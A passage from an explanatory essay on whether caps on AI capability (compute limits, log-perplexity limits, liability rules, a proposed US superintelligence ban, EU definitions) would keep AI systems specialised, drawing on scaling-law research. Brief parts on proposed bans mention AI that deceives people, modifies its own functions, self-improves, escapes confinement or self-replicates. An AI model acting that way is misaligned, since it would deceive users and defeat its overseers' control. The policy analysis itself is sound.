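# Capability caps and specialised AI: whether limits on general capability would keep AI systems narrow, and what that would do to safety

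## General, specialised and capped AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess engine only plays chess, while a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT drafts letters, translates, explains tax rules and repairs computer code. Almost a billion people now use broad systems of this sort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Bengio and colleagues also point out that breadth brings risks, because a system that writes working code can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

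Several current proposals call for a capability cap, a rule that forbids building or using AI beyond a stated level. They differ over how to measure that level, but they broadly aim to limit general systems and leave specialised tools unrestricted. Supporters hope this would keep the medical, scientific and industrial uses of AI without allowing a system that can do nearly everything.

Whether a cap would lead to a world of specialised systems depends partly on engineering and cost. It also depends partly on what "specialised" means, because people use the word in several ways.

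### What makes a system general

Bengio and colleagues define "general-purpose AI" as models and systems that can handle many kinds of task rather than specialising in a single function or field. Their glossary defines narrow AI as AI that handles only one task or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess, identifying animal species or ranking web search results.

A general-purpose AI system is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, or that developers can adapt to do them. A specialised (or narrow) system is competent in one task or a small family of tasks. Many commercial products fall between the two. These are derived specialists, meaning general-purpose models that have been tuned for one domain and may keep much of their original breadth.

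A separate concept, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a hypothetical AI that would equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Some writers recognise only AGI and narrow AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), for example, puts large language models such as GPT in the same "domain-specific" class as programs that play Go. That usage is consistent, but it makes the question of whether caps would keep AI systems narrow trivial, since every system on the market would already count as specialised.

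Even with better terms, someone has to decide what counts as one task. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates posts on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or just "predicting the next piece of text", and the model looks very general under the first description and very narrow under the last. They propose counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which they admit is not fully rigorous. This measure sensibly allows a system to be very complicated inside and still count as specialised, in the way that a company with accountants, a sales team and a personnel department may sell a single service.

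### Breadth, depth and autonomy

All of these definitions concern breadth, meaning the number of distinct tasks that a system can do competently. People who talk about "powerful" or "advanced" AI usually also have in mind depth, which is how well the system does each task, and autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person supervising the steps.

An AI system's breadth and depth can vary independently. A good chess engine has more depth at its one task than any human player, but almost no breadth. Current general-purpose systems have great breadth but uneven depth. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged", because the same system can pass a graduate-level science test and then fail at something basic. It is therefore a little misleading to speak of a general system as having a single capability level, since its depth varies from task to task.

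Autonomy is also separate from breadth. A chatbot that answers questions and then waits is broad but has very little autonomy. An AI agent, which plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight, has much more autonomy and can be broad or narrow. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions lethal autonomous weapons as a military use of narrow AI. Such a weapon may perform a single task without human oversight.

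This matters for caps because a rule that limits one of these properties can leave the others unchanged. A chatbot whose depth is capped still does many things, only less well than it might have, so the cap does not make it narrow.

### Models, systems and how developers train them

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with other components. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers also write "scaffolding", software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes and use tools. A cap can therefore apply to the model or to the system, and a developer can make a system more capable without changing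 the model inside it.

Developers build a large model in stages. The first, pretraining, takes the most computation. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the errors.

The score for this exercise is the loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

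L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next. Lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the uncertainty of a blind guess among four equally likely options. Researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that memorising the training data earns no credit.

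The loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, which does not directly show how well it will do at chemistry or contract law.

Post-training comes next and draws out or adds particular skills. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not. This works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

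Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set.

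Transfer is the improvement on one task that comes from training on others. It matters to the argument over caps because, if transfer is strong, a developer who wants an excellent narrow tool may have to build a broad model first. A service that recommends films, for example, predicts one viewer's taste much better if it also learns from similar viewers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect this to Stein's paradox, a statistical result showing that, for three or more separate quantities, an estimator that pools the data can always achieve a lower total expected error than one that treats each quantity alone. They add that the result ignores the computation required, which could still favour specialists.

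Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because it relies on a stronger model, distillation cannot by itself push the best capabilities higher, but it can spread existing ones to small models that took little compute to train.

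### Four cases

A chess engine is specialised under every definition above, and it shows why compute is a poor measure of breadth. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks. Since nobody can list all those tasks, the European Commission uses a rough test based on whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. A model that only plays chess falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, as does a weather model of the same size. A speech-transcription model of that size meets both criteria, but the Commission would still exclude it if it did nothing else well.

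AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. It predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, which most people would call a specialised job. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless list it as general-purpose AI, because scientists can adapt models of this type to several other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing cyclic peptides. Their glossary, however, describes AI tools trained on biological or chemical data as "specialised AI models". Under the Commission's rough test, AlphaFold 3 would not count as general-purpose, because it produces neither language nor pictures from text, but the Commission allows exceptions for models that turn out to be general anyway.

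AlphaFold 3 can reasonably be called either broad or narrow, since it is broad within structural biology but narrow relative to human work as a whole. A cap based on the first definition could restrict it, while one based on the European test probably would not. This difference matters a lot because supporters of specialised AI would presumably want to protect such a tool.

The coding model is a derived specialist. A developer takes a language model already trained on a huge range of text and tunes it to write software. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 explicitly counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after someone adapts it to narrower tasks, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) classifies a general model fine-tuned for prediction the same way. This seems right as a default, because tuning uses far less data than pretraining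 and does not guarantee that the model loses its earlier abilities.

Coding adds a further complication because a program can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Users can give it a much wider range of jobs than its name suggests. European law mostly exempts companies that tune an existing general-purpose model from a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

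The last case, a chatbot with tools, is a general-purpose system, and the tools give it more autonomy than the bare model has. A company can easily make it look narrower by instructing it to act only as, say, a medical appointment scheduler and selling it as a scheduling assistant.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably models follow such instructions. It used written policies to turn each model into 21 single-purpose agents, then asked them openly off-topic factual exam questions that they should have refused. In English, three of the larger models failed to refuse an average of 12.24% of these questions. Qwen-3 (235B) failed on fewer than 1% and Llama-3.3 (70B) on about 30%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 (8B) failed on about three quarters. So some models can keep to a narrow role fairly reliably when nobody tries to trick them. Even then, the refusal is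 a behaviour of the product, and the underlying model can still answer the question under different instructions.

### Two claims, and three meanings of "specialised"

The case for capping general AI systems and leaving specialised ones unrestricted rests on two claims. The first is that, under a cap, specialised systems would do most of the work that people give to AI. The second is that this would be safer than having no cap.

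The claim that a cap would make specialised systems dominant and the claim that it would make AI safer need separate tests, because either could be true without the other. If a cap froze general systems at roughly their present level, people might still use them for most things, because one fairly good assistant for everything is convenient. Specialised systems would then never become dominant, but the cap could still have made the world safer by preventing more dangerous general systems from being built. If specialised systems did become dominant, AI would not automatically be safe. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 attributes biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations to narrow AI, and a system with very deep capability in a dangerous field could do much more harm.

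Both claims also depend on what "specialised" means. It can mean that each product offers its users only a few services. Companies already sell products like this, such as customer-service bots that run on another company's general model. But all of these products could run on a single very broad model, and anyone who stole that model or got around its instructions could use all of its abilities.

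A stricter meaning is that the models themselves are narrow, with little competence outside their own tasks. The chess engine meets this standard, but the tuned coding model probably does not. If transfer matters as much as many developers think, narrow models may be hard to build for some of the most valuable jobs, and the claim that they would dominate is much harder to defend.

In the most demanding sense, keeping AI narrow means that no combination of systems is general either, and building only narrow models does not guarantee this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, in principle, any general capability of a computer is a composition of a very large number of specialised operations. For example, each circuit in an ordinary processor does something trivial, but together the circuits can run any program. Larger components might combine in a similar way. In Eric Drexler's model of AI services,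 many bounded services jointly cover what one general agent could do. An inspector who examined such services one at a time would find only specialised systems, even if together they could do almost anything a user asked.

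## What each kind of cap restricts and what it leaves free

A cap needs a quantity that an inspector can check. Current proposals use the computation that goes into a model, its skill at predicting text, the share of fields in which it outperforms people, or whether it has some dangerous ability. Only the share of fields measures breadth, and there is no agreed way to count it. A developer who obeys one of the other caps may have no particular reason to build a narrow system.

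### Caps on computation

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, March 2025) proposes that governments limit how much computation AI systems may use. No model could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce its outputs, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Both numbers are starting points that governments could adjust. No system had taken as much as 10^27 FLOP to train when Aguirre wrote, so the total limit would have banned nothing then.

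Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips answering users' requests. His speed limit is 100 times higher, equivalent to about 100,000 of these chips. A cluster running at that limit would use up the 10^27 FLOP allowance in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months.

These limits apply regardless of what a model does. They would ban a climate model that needed 10^28 FLOP, even if it could only forecast rainfall, but would allow a chatbot that took 10^26 FLOP to train to be as broad as its developer could make it with that much compute. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He doubts that a compute limit would prevent a disruptive AGI unless the limit were quite low, and he mainly wants it to rule out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

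Aguirre's method of enforcement makes it even harder to treat narrow models separately. He would rely on the few companies that make AI chips, whose hardware could meter its own use, and he sees an advantage in inspectors needing no direct access to data or models. But an inspector who sees only a count of operations cannot tell a protein model from a chatbot. Attested training, another hardware feature he describes, might help because it produces cryptographic proof of the code and data that went into a model. A government that wanted to exempt large scientific models could demand that proof, though developers would lose some privacy.

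In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre nonetheless predicts that his limits would lead companies to put their resources into making smaller models better, more diverse and more specialised, instead of simply making models bigger.

A limit on training compute could plausibly push companies toward specialised models, because it applies to each model and not to each company. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a company with the money for 10^28 FLOP could train ten models at the limit. Ten near-identical generalists would be worth little more than one, so the company would have some reason to spend the spare money on specialists. It would do so only if a specialist trained at the limit beat a generalist trained at the limit by enough for customers to notice. The pressure to specialise would also ease as training methods improved and each operation produced more capability.

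Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill they introduced in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

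This threshold is one hundredth of Aguirre's limit but still 100 times the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses in its rough test for general-purpose models. A developer could therefore obey the pause and still build general-purpose systems, though they would be smaller than the largest ones.

### Liability for systems that are general, capable and autonomous

Aguirre's compute limit would leave a lot of powerful general AI legal, so he adds a liability rule. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which correspond to the autonomy, breadth and depth defined earlier. He calls this combination the triple intersection.

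A company that built or ran such a system would face strict liability, so an injured person could claim damages without proving fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product would be liable and they would have to settle the shares among themselves. In some cases, individuals would face criminal liability. Aguirre hopes that companies would respond by not building full AGI until they could make it trustworthy and controllable.

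Under what Aguirre calls "safe harbors", a developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. A self-driving car qualifies because it is narrow, although it acts on its own. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are modest, and a very capable general system can qualify if it is largely unable to act on its own. Developers could also qualify by keeping a system's compute small or by giving strong enough guarantees that people can control it.

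Making a system narrow is thus only one of several ways to avoid the liability rule. A company that already has a broad chatbot would probably find it cheaper to restrict what the chatbot does unsupervised than to replace it with a set of specialised systems. The chatbot would then be passive, and so less dangerous on Aguirre's account, but as general as before. The rule gives companies a strong reason to specialise mainly where a product needs both skill and autonomy to be useful, as a driverless car does.

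Whether the exemption pushed developers towards narrow systems would depend largely on how strictly courts judged claims that a system is passive. Aguirre concedes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. If courts agreed and refused the exemption to most chatbots, developers would have a much stronger reason to build narrow systems. If courts accepted a promise to keep the chatbot under tight control, most developers would have little reason to give up breadth.

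Regulation would still cover some specialised systems. Aguirre also proposes licences whose requirements rise with general capability, but he would probably place an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

In *Engineering the future*, however, he endorses composite systems that are highly general and highly capable, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor and control the whole. His proposal therefore does not aim to keep every combination of systems narrow.

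### Caps on log-perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed a limit based on log-perplexity, a model's loss on held-out text. He published the scores of several OpenAI models to start the discussion. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model with a log-perplexity of L typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−L.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
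|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | New answers to open mathematical problems |
| The range ahead | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 50% | Unknown |

The differences in score look small next to the changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the scores and abilities improved together but questions how much one caused the other, since nearly everything about these models was improving over the same period.

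Pachocki wants the leading developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until researchers reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He does not say what score the first limit should be.

OpenAI endorsed the general idea in a statement later that month. It called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for safeguards before developers pass each threshold. These limits would be checkpoints rather than a permanent ceiling. OpenAI assumes that general systems will exceed human intelligence and leaves open only by how much, so it is not proposing that AI be restricted to specialised tools.

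A cap on log-perplexity would still restrict many specialised scientific models less than a cap on compute would. AlphaFold 3 does not predict text, so it has no meaningful score on this test, and its developer could train a successor with any amount of compute. The same is true of chess engines and weather models, and legislators would not have to write an exemption for any of these systems.

Text specialists could have more trouble staying within a cap. The scores that Pachocki published measure how well the models predict OpenAI's internal codebase, so a model that knows only programming could do extremely well. Lower scores are better. If the limit were 0.70, a coding specialist that scored 0.69 would break it, while a general model that scored 0.72 would be legal even if it were better at law, medicine and chemistry than any earlier model.

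A developer near the limit could also comply by leaving some of the code out of its training data. That would make the model worse at programming but would hardly turn it into a specialist.

Pachocki acknowledges that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If the test used ordinary prose instead, the cap would probably restrict the general model but not the coding specialist. Whoever chose the test would therefore largely decide which specialists the cap left unrestricted.

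### Four weaknesses of a log-perplexity cap

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure, one of which is that companies are hard to compare because they use different training data and test sets. Mowshowitz points out that they also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. This affects the score because log-perplexity is an average per token. If a model's total error on a passage is 910, its score is 0.91 when the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and about 1.01 when it cuts the passage into 900.

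Companies can get round this if they cooperate. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test set, so the figures are comparable. Suleyman calls this a special case and suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, which divides the error by the length of the raw text and so does not depend on the tokenizer. A test set that many companies shared might also end up in training data, which would inflate the scores.

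Another weakness is that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki also notes that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. In symbols,

L = H + D

where H is the unavoidable error and D is the part that a better model could remove. If H were 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would cut D from 0.16 to 0.08, which is half. If H were 0.30, the same improvement would cut D from 0.46 to 0.38, or only about a sixth. Both values of H are invented, but they show why a series of evenly spaced limits could allow very uneven jumps in ability. Pachocki expects that small gains near the floor will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

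The remaining weakness, and the one most relevant to specialisation, is that the score reflects pretraining and does not capture advances made elsewhere. Pachocki's main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This greatly increased what models could do without lowering their log-perplexity.

Mowshowitz's reading of the published scores suggests how large this gap is. He finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. OpenAI changed its tokenizer during this period and the scores may not correct for that, so they could hide some progress in pretraining. Even so, a cap set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 might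 well have permitted most of the improvement that followed.

This is also some of the best evidence about how a developer behaves when its pretraining scores stop improving. OpenAI found ways to get more out of general systems rather than turning to narrow ones. The comparison is imperfect because no law capped its models at the time, but a company under a log-perplexity cap could do the same and would have a stronger reason to. It could also tune one capped base model into any number of specialised models.

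The measure has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains from better pretraining methods as well as from more hardware. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who for this reason considers the measure a much better basis for limits.

### Legal definitions based on breadth

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to restricting breadth itself. In September 2026, its sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence in a way that would greatly affect general-purpose systems.

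Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. It refers to AI that exceeds human performance and capabilities "across most domains" and mentions neither matching people nor easy modification.

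Under the earlier wording, a general assistant that matched people at a wide range of office work might have been illegal. The reference to modification could also have covered a product that looked narrow but ran on a very broad model. Under the later wording, a company could sell a system that equals people at everything, as long as it does not surpass them in most domains. The earlier definition would have put much more pressure on developers to specialise.

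The later cap still gives any developer that wants superhuman performance a reason to specialise. It lets a system surpass people by any margin, provided it does so in no more than half of all domains. If a regulator divided human work into 100 domains, a system could legally beat people in 50 of them but not in 51. A developer could then build two legal systems that together surpassed people in all 100.

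The number of domains counted would also depend heavily on how the regulator drew the boundaries between them. A scientific model would look broader if physics, chemistry and biology were three domains than if they were one. The translation tool that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe raises the same difficulty.

The bill's second definition of superintelligence covers any system capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition does not require breadth, so a specialised system could in principle meet it. The press release lists no exemption for specialised AI, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs.

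None of this is law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, which Landes wrote after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, identifies the two versions as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that both remain in committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 to benefit from the new majority.

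The EU's AI Act takes a milder approach to breadth, giving providers of general-purpose models extra duties but still letting them build the models. Aguirre criticises the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. A developer can avoid the extra duties by keeping a model narrow, but this mostly saves compliance work, and few companies would give up a profitable general model for that alone.

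### Bans on dangerous abilities, and limits on pace

A government could ban particular abilities, regardless of how broad a system is. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar also wants to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Aguirre suggests similar bans, for example on systems designed to escape confinement or replicate themselves.

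Such a ban could cover many current systems. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that AI already in use has the forbidden traits by the sponsors' own account. The press release in the Orlando Advocate partly supports this, as it describes existing models that can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Since the sponsors clearly do not want to outlaw every chatbot, a regulator would have to decide how much of each trait to allow.

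A strict version of the ban would put general-purpose systems at a disadvantage. A model trained on a very large body of text learns some chemistry, persuasion and programming whether or not its developer wants it to, while a translation model or a chess engine is unlikely to help a weapons designer. This would give developers some reason to build narrow systems. They could also try to remove the forbidden abilities from a general model and keep the rest, which they would find much more attractive if it worked.

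The same ban could severely restrict some specialised tools. A model that designs proteins for medicine might also help someone design a toxin, and its narrowness would not exempt it from the ban. Biology is one of the fields where supporters of caps most want specialised AI, so a badly drafted ban could remove some of the tools they hope to protect.

Limits on pace restrict even less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called on the industry to pace its most advanced work. This would limit how fast capabilities grow, but not how broad they could eventually become. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do to measures such as log-perplexity, but has not named a specific alternative. He also reports that, in its stock-market filing, the company distinguishes the call for pacing from its own plans for developing and releasing models.

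A slower pace would give makers of specialised tools more time to win customers before the next general model arrived. But a company deciding whether to spend five years on a specialised product would still have to assume that stronger general systems were coming.

The table compares these measures by what they would leave developers free to do. The last column is a judgement about incentives, since no country has tried most of these measures.

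| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves free | Pressure to specialise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's compute limits | Total operations and running speed | Any model within the limits, however broad | Weak, unless specialists clearly beat generalists of the same size |
| The Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | Smaller general-purpose systems | Weak, for the same reason |
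| Aguirre's liability rule | Systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous | Systems that are weak, narrow or passive | Strong for products that need autonomy, weak for chatbots |
| Pachocki's log-perplexity limits | How well a base model predicts a chosen test set | Models that do not predict text, and all post-training | Weak, because developers can keep improving general models after pretraining |
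| The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Systems that surpass people in most domains or could disempower humanity | General systems at human level, and superhuman ability in a minority of domains | Strong only for developers seeking superhuman ability |
| The EU's general-purpose category | Nothing outright, but providers take on extra duties | All levels of breadth | Slight |
| Bans on dangerous abilities | The named abilities, in broad and narrow systems alike | General systems without those abilities | Uncertain, and lower if developers can remove single abilities |
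| Limits on pace | The speed of progress | Every level of breadth, eventually | Temporary at most |

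## How a limited training budget divides between breadth and depth

The simplest argument that a specialist would beat a generalist trained at the same compute limit is that a model stores everything it learns in a fixed number of parameters. The parameters it uses for French poetry are therefore not free for organic chemistry. The developer faces a similar choice over training data, because each token of poetry uses computation that could have gone to a token of chemistry.

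The mathematical theory in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) assumes that the number of concepts a language model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, so a model half the size can learn half as many. If that is roughly right, a specialist model can save a lot of capacity by leaving out concepts its task never uses. But it cannot leave out everything outside its task, because in the same theory a model acquires advanced skills only after the simpler skills they depend on.

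Training on other subjects can also help a specialist, since a model that has read about physics may learn more from each chemistry textbook. Whether this outweighs the loss of training on the specialty itself depends a lot on the size of the model and on how much material there is in the specialty.

### Competition in small models and synergy in larger ones

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, measured how this balance changes as models grow. They ran more than 250 experiments on models with between 8 million and 30 billion parameters, using seven kinds of data that included text, speech, images, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. Some models learned from one kind of data, while others learned from two kinds in equal amounts. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that they fitted to the mixed models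 is

L(i, j) = ½ × [L(i) + L(j)] − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is now the number of parameters and D the total number of training tokens. L(i) and L(j) are the losses of two models of the same size that each learned from one kind of data. S is the synergy, meaning the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure competition, and both shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The researchers estimated S and the other constants separately for each pair.

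Because the synergy S stays the same while the competition shrinks, any pair with some synergy should eventually reach a size at which the two cancel out. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this the competition barrier. On average, one mixed model does worse than two separate models below this size and better above it.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that a model would cross the barrier with the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP in total. The team then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier as predicted. The predicted compute is less than a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin, so none of the compute caps now under discussion would keep developers below this barrier.

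The team also saw the competition during training. One model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving on speech for roughly 15,000 steps while it kept learning from text. Such stalls were less common in larger models, presumably because they had enough capacity to learn both at once.

This is good evidence that competition fades with size, but the team tested its prediction at full scale on only one pair. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out that the barrier follows from treating synergy as a constant. It adds that there are hints of a similar threshold in a later study of 457 image-and-text models.

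The comparison also favours the mixed model more than a cap would. Each of the two separate models was trained on half as many tokens as the mixed model, so the pair together used the same amount of compute. A cap on each model would let a speech specialist use the whole allowance for speech, so at the same size it could train on twice as much speech as in this comparison. The experiment does not show that the mixed model would still perform better.

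### How languages share a model

Longer lists of tasks give a better idea of what breadth costs. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using more than 400 languages. They wanted to measure the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model gets worse at each language as its developers add more. For a model that learns K languages in equal amounts, they fitted

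L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

where L∞ is the unavoidable error and D is the number of tokens in each language. The exponent φ came out at 0.11, so each language needs a somewhat bigger model when it has to share. The exponent ψ came out at −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because the others help a little.

Together, these effects mean that covering r times as many languages equally well takes about r^0.97 times the compute. Covering four times as many would take 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, or about 3.8 times the compute. Four separate models would take four times the compute, so the broad model saves only about 4%.

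This result favours specialists under a per-model compute cap. By the same formula, a model of 50 languages would need about 44 times the compute of a single-language model to match it in that language. With the same compute, the single-language model would therefore have a real advantage, at least if it had enough text to train on.

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much individual languages help one another. They compared a model trained on a single language with one trained on an equal split of that language and another. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt. At 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a second language usually hurt somewhat. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, though, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages.

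Larger models showed less of this interference. But for the language pairs that interfered with each other, scores moved closer to zero rather than becoming clearly positive, so competition can fade without the languages helping each other much. It is hard to know how far this applies to other kinds of breadth, because two languages often express the same facts in different words, while law and chemistry mostly contain different facts.

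In the same study, researchers made derived specialists by taking models with 2 billion parameters that had already learned from many languages and training them further on one. These models did better at first than models trained on that language from scratch, which caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

A developer with a small amount of domain data would usually do better to tune a general model than to train a specialised model from scratch. This comparison leaves out the training of the general model, which had already been trained on a trillion tokens. If a cap counted all the training behind a product, the tuned model's total would be much higher. A company could still train the general model once and tune it many times.

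### Choosing the training mixture

A developer with a fixed budget can also choose any mixture between complete breadth and complete specialisation. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, worked out how to predict the best one. The simpler of their two main formulas is

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i × h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where h_i is the share of training data that comes from domain i. The constants C_i and γ_i describe how much that domain helps with the target task. Under this formula, the best mixture is the same for models of every size. Their other formula lets the best mixture change with size, and both predicted the losses of models with up to 8 billion parameters quite accurately from experiments on much smaller ones.

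For a developer who wants a model to do well in only one of its training domains, the best mixture is almost entirely data from that domain, provided the domains are distinct. But Shukor and colleagues assume unlimited fresh data from every domain, which they admit is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources.

They also trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, changing only the mixture of training data. They tailored one mixture to OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not part of the training data. The model trained on that mixture scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, while the model trained on the training data's standard mixture scored 25%, the same as guessing. The mixture can therefore make a large difference at a fixed budget. The model tailored to OpenHermes also did best overall on the general tests, so choosing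 a specific target does not always produce a narrow model.

The exact formula may well change. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a different formula yields better mixtures than Shukor and colleagues' simpler one in all four settings it covers. The assumption of unlimited data matters more for caps than the exact formula does, because many valuable domains have rather little data.

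### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They use a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, usually known as the Chinchilla law, but only for its shape. Suppose that a model's loss in one domain, above the lowest loss that any model could reach, is

406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where D is the amount of useful domain data that the model has seen. The training compute is C = 6 × N × (all tokens processed).

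In this example, two developers each want a good model of tax law, and only 10 billion tokens of text on the subject exist. The specialist trains only on these tokens and gains nothing from repeating them. The generalist draws 5% of its training tokens from tax law, up to the same 10 billion, and the rest from other subjects. Through transfer, each of those other tokens helps with tax law a tenth as much as a tax-law token does. Each developer chooses the model size with the lowest loss.

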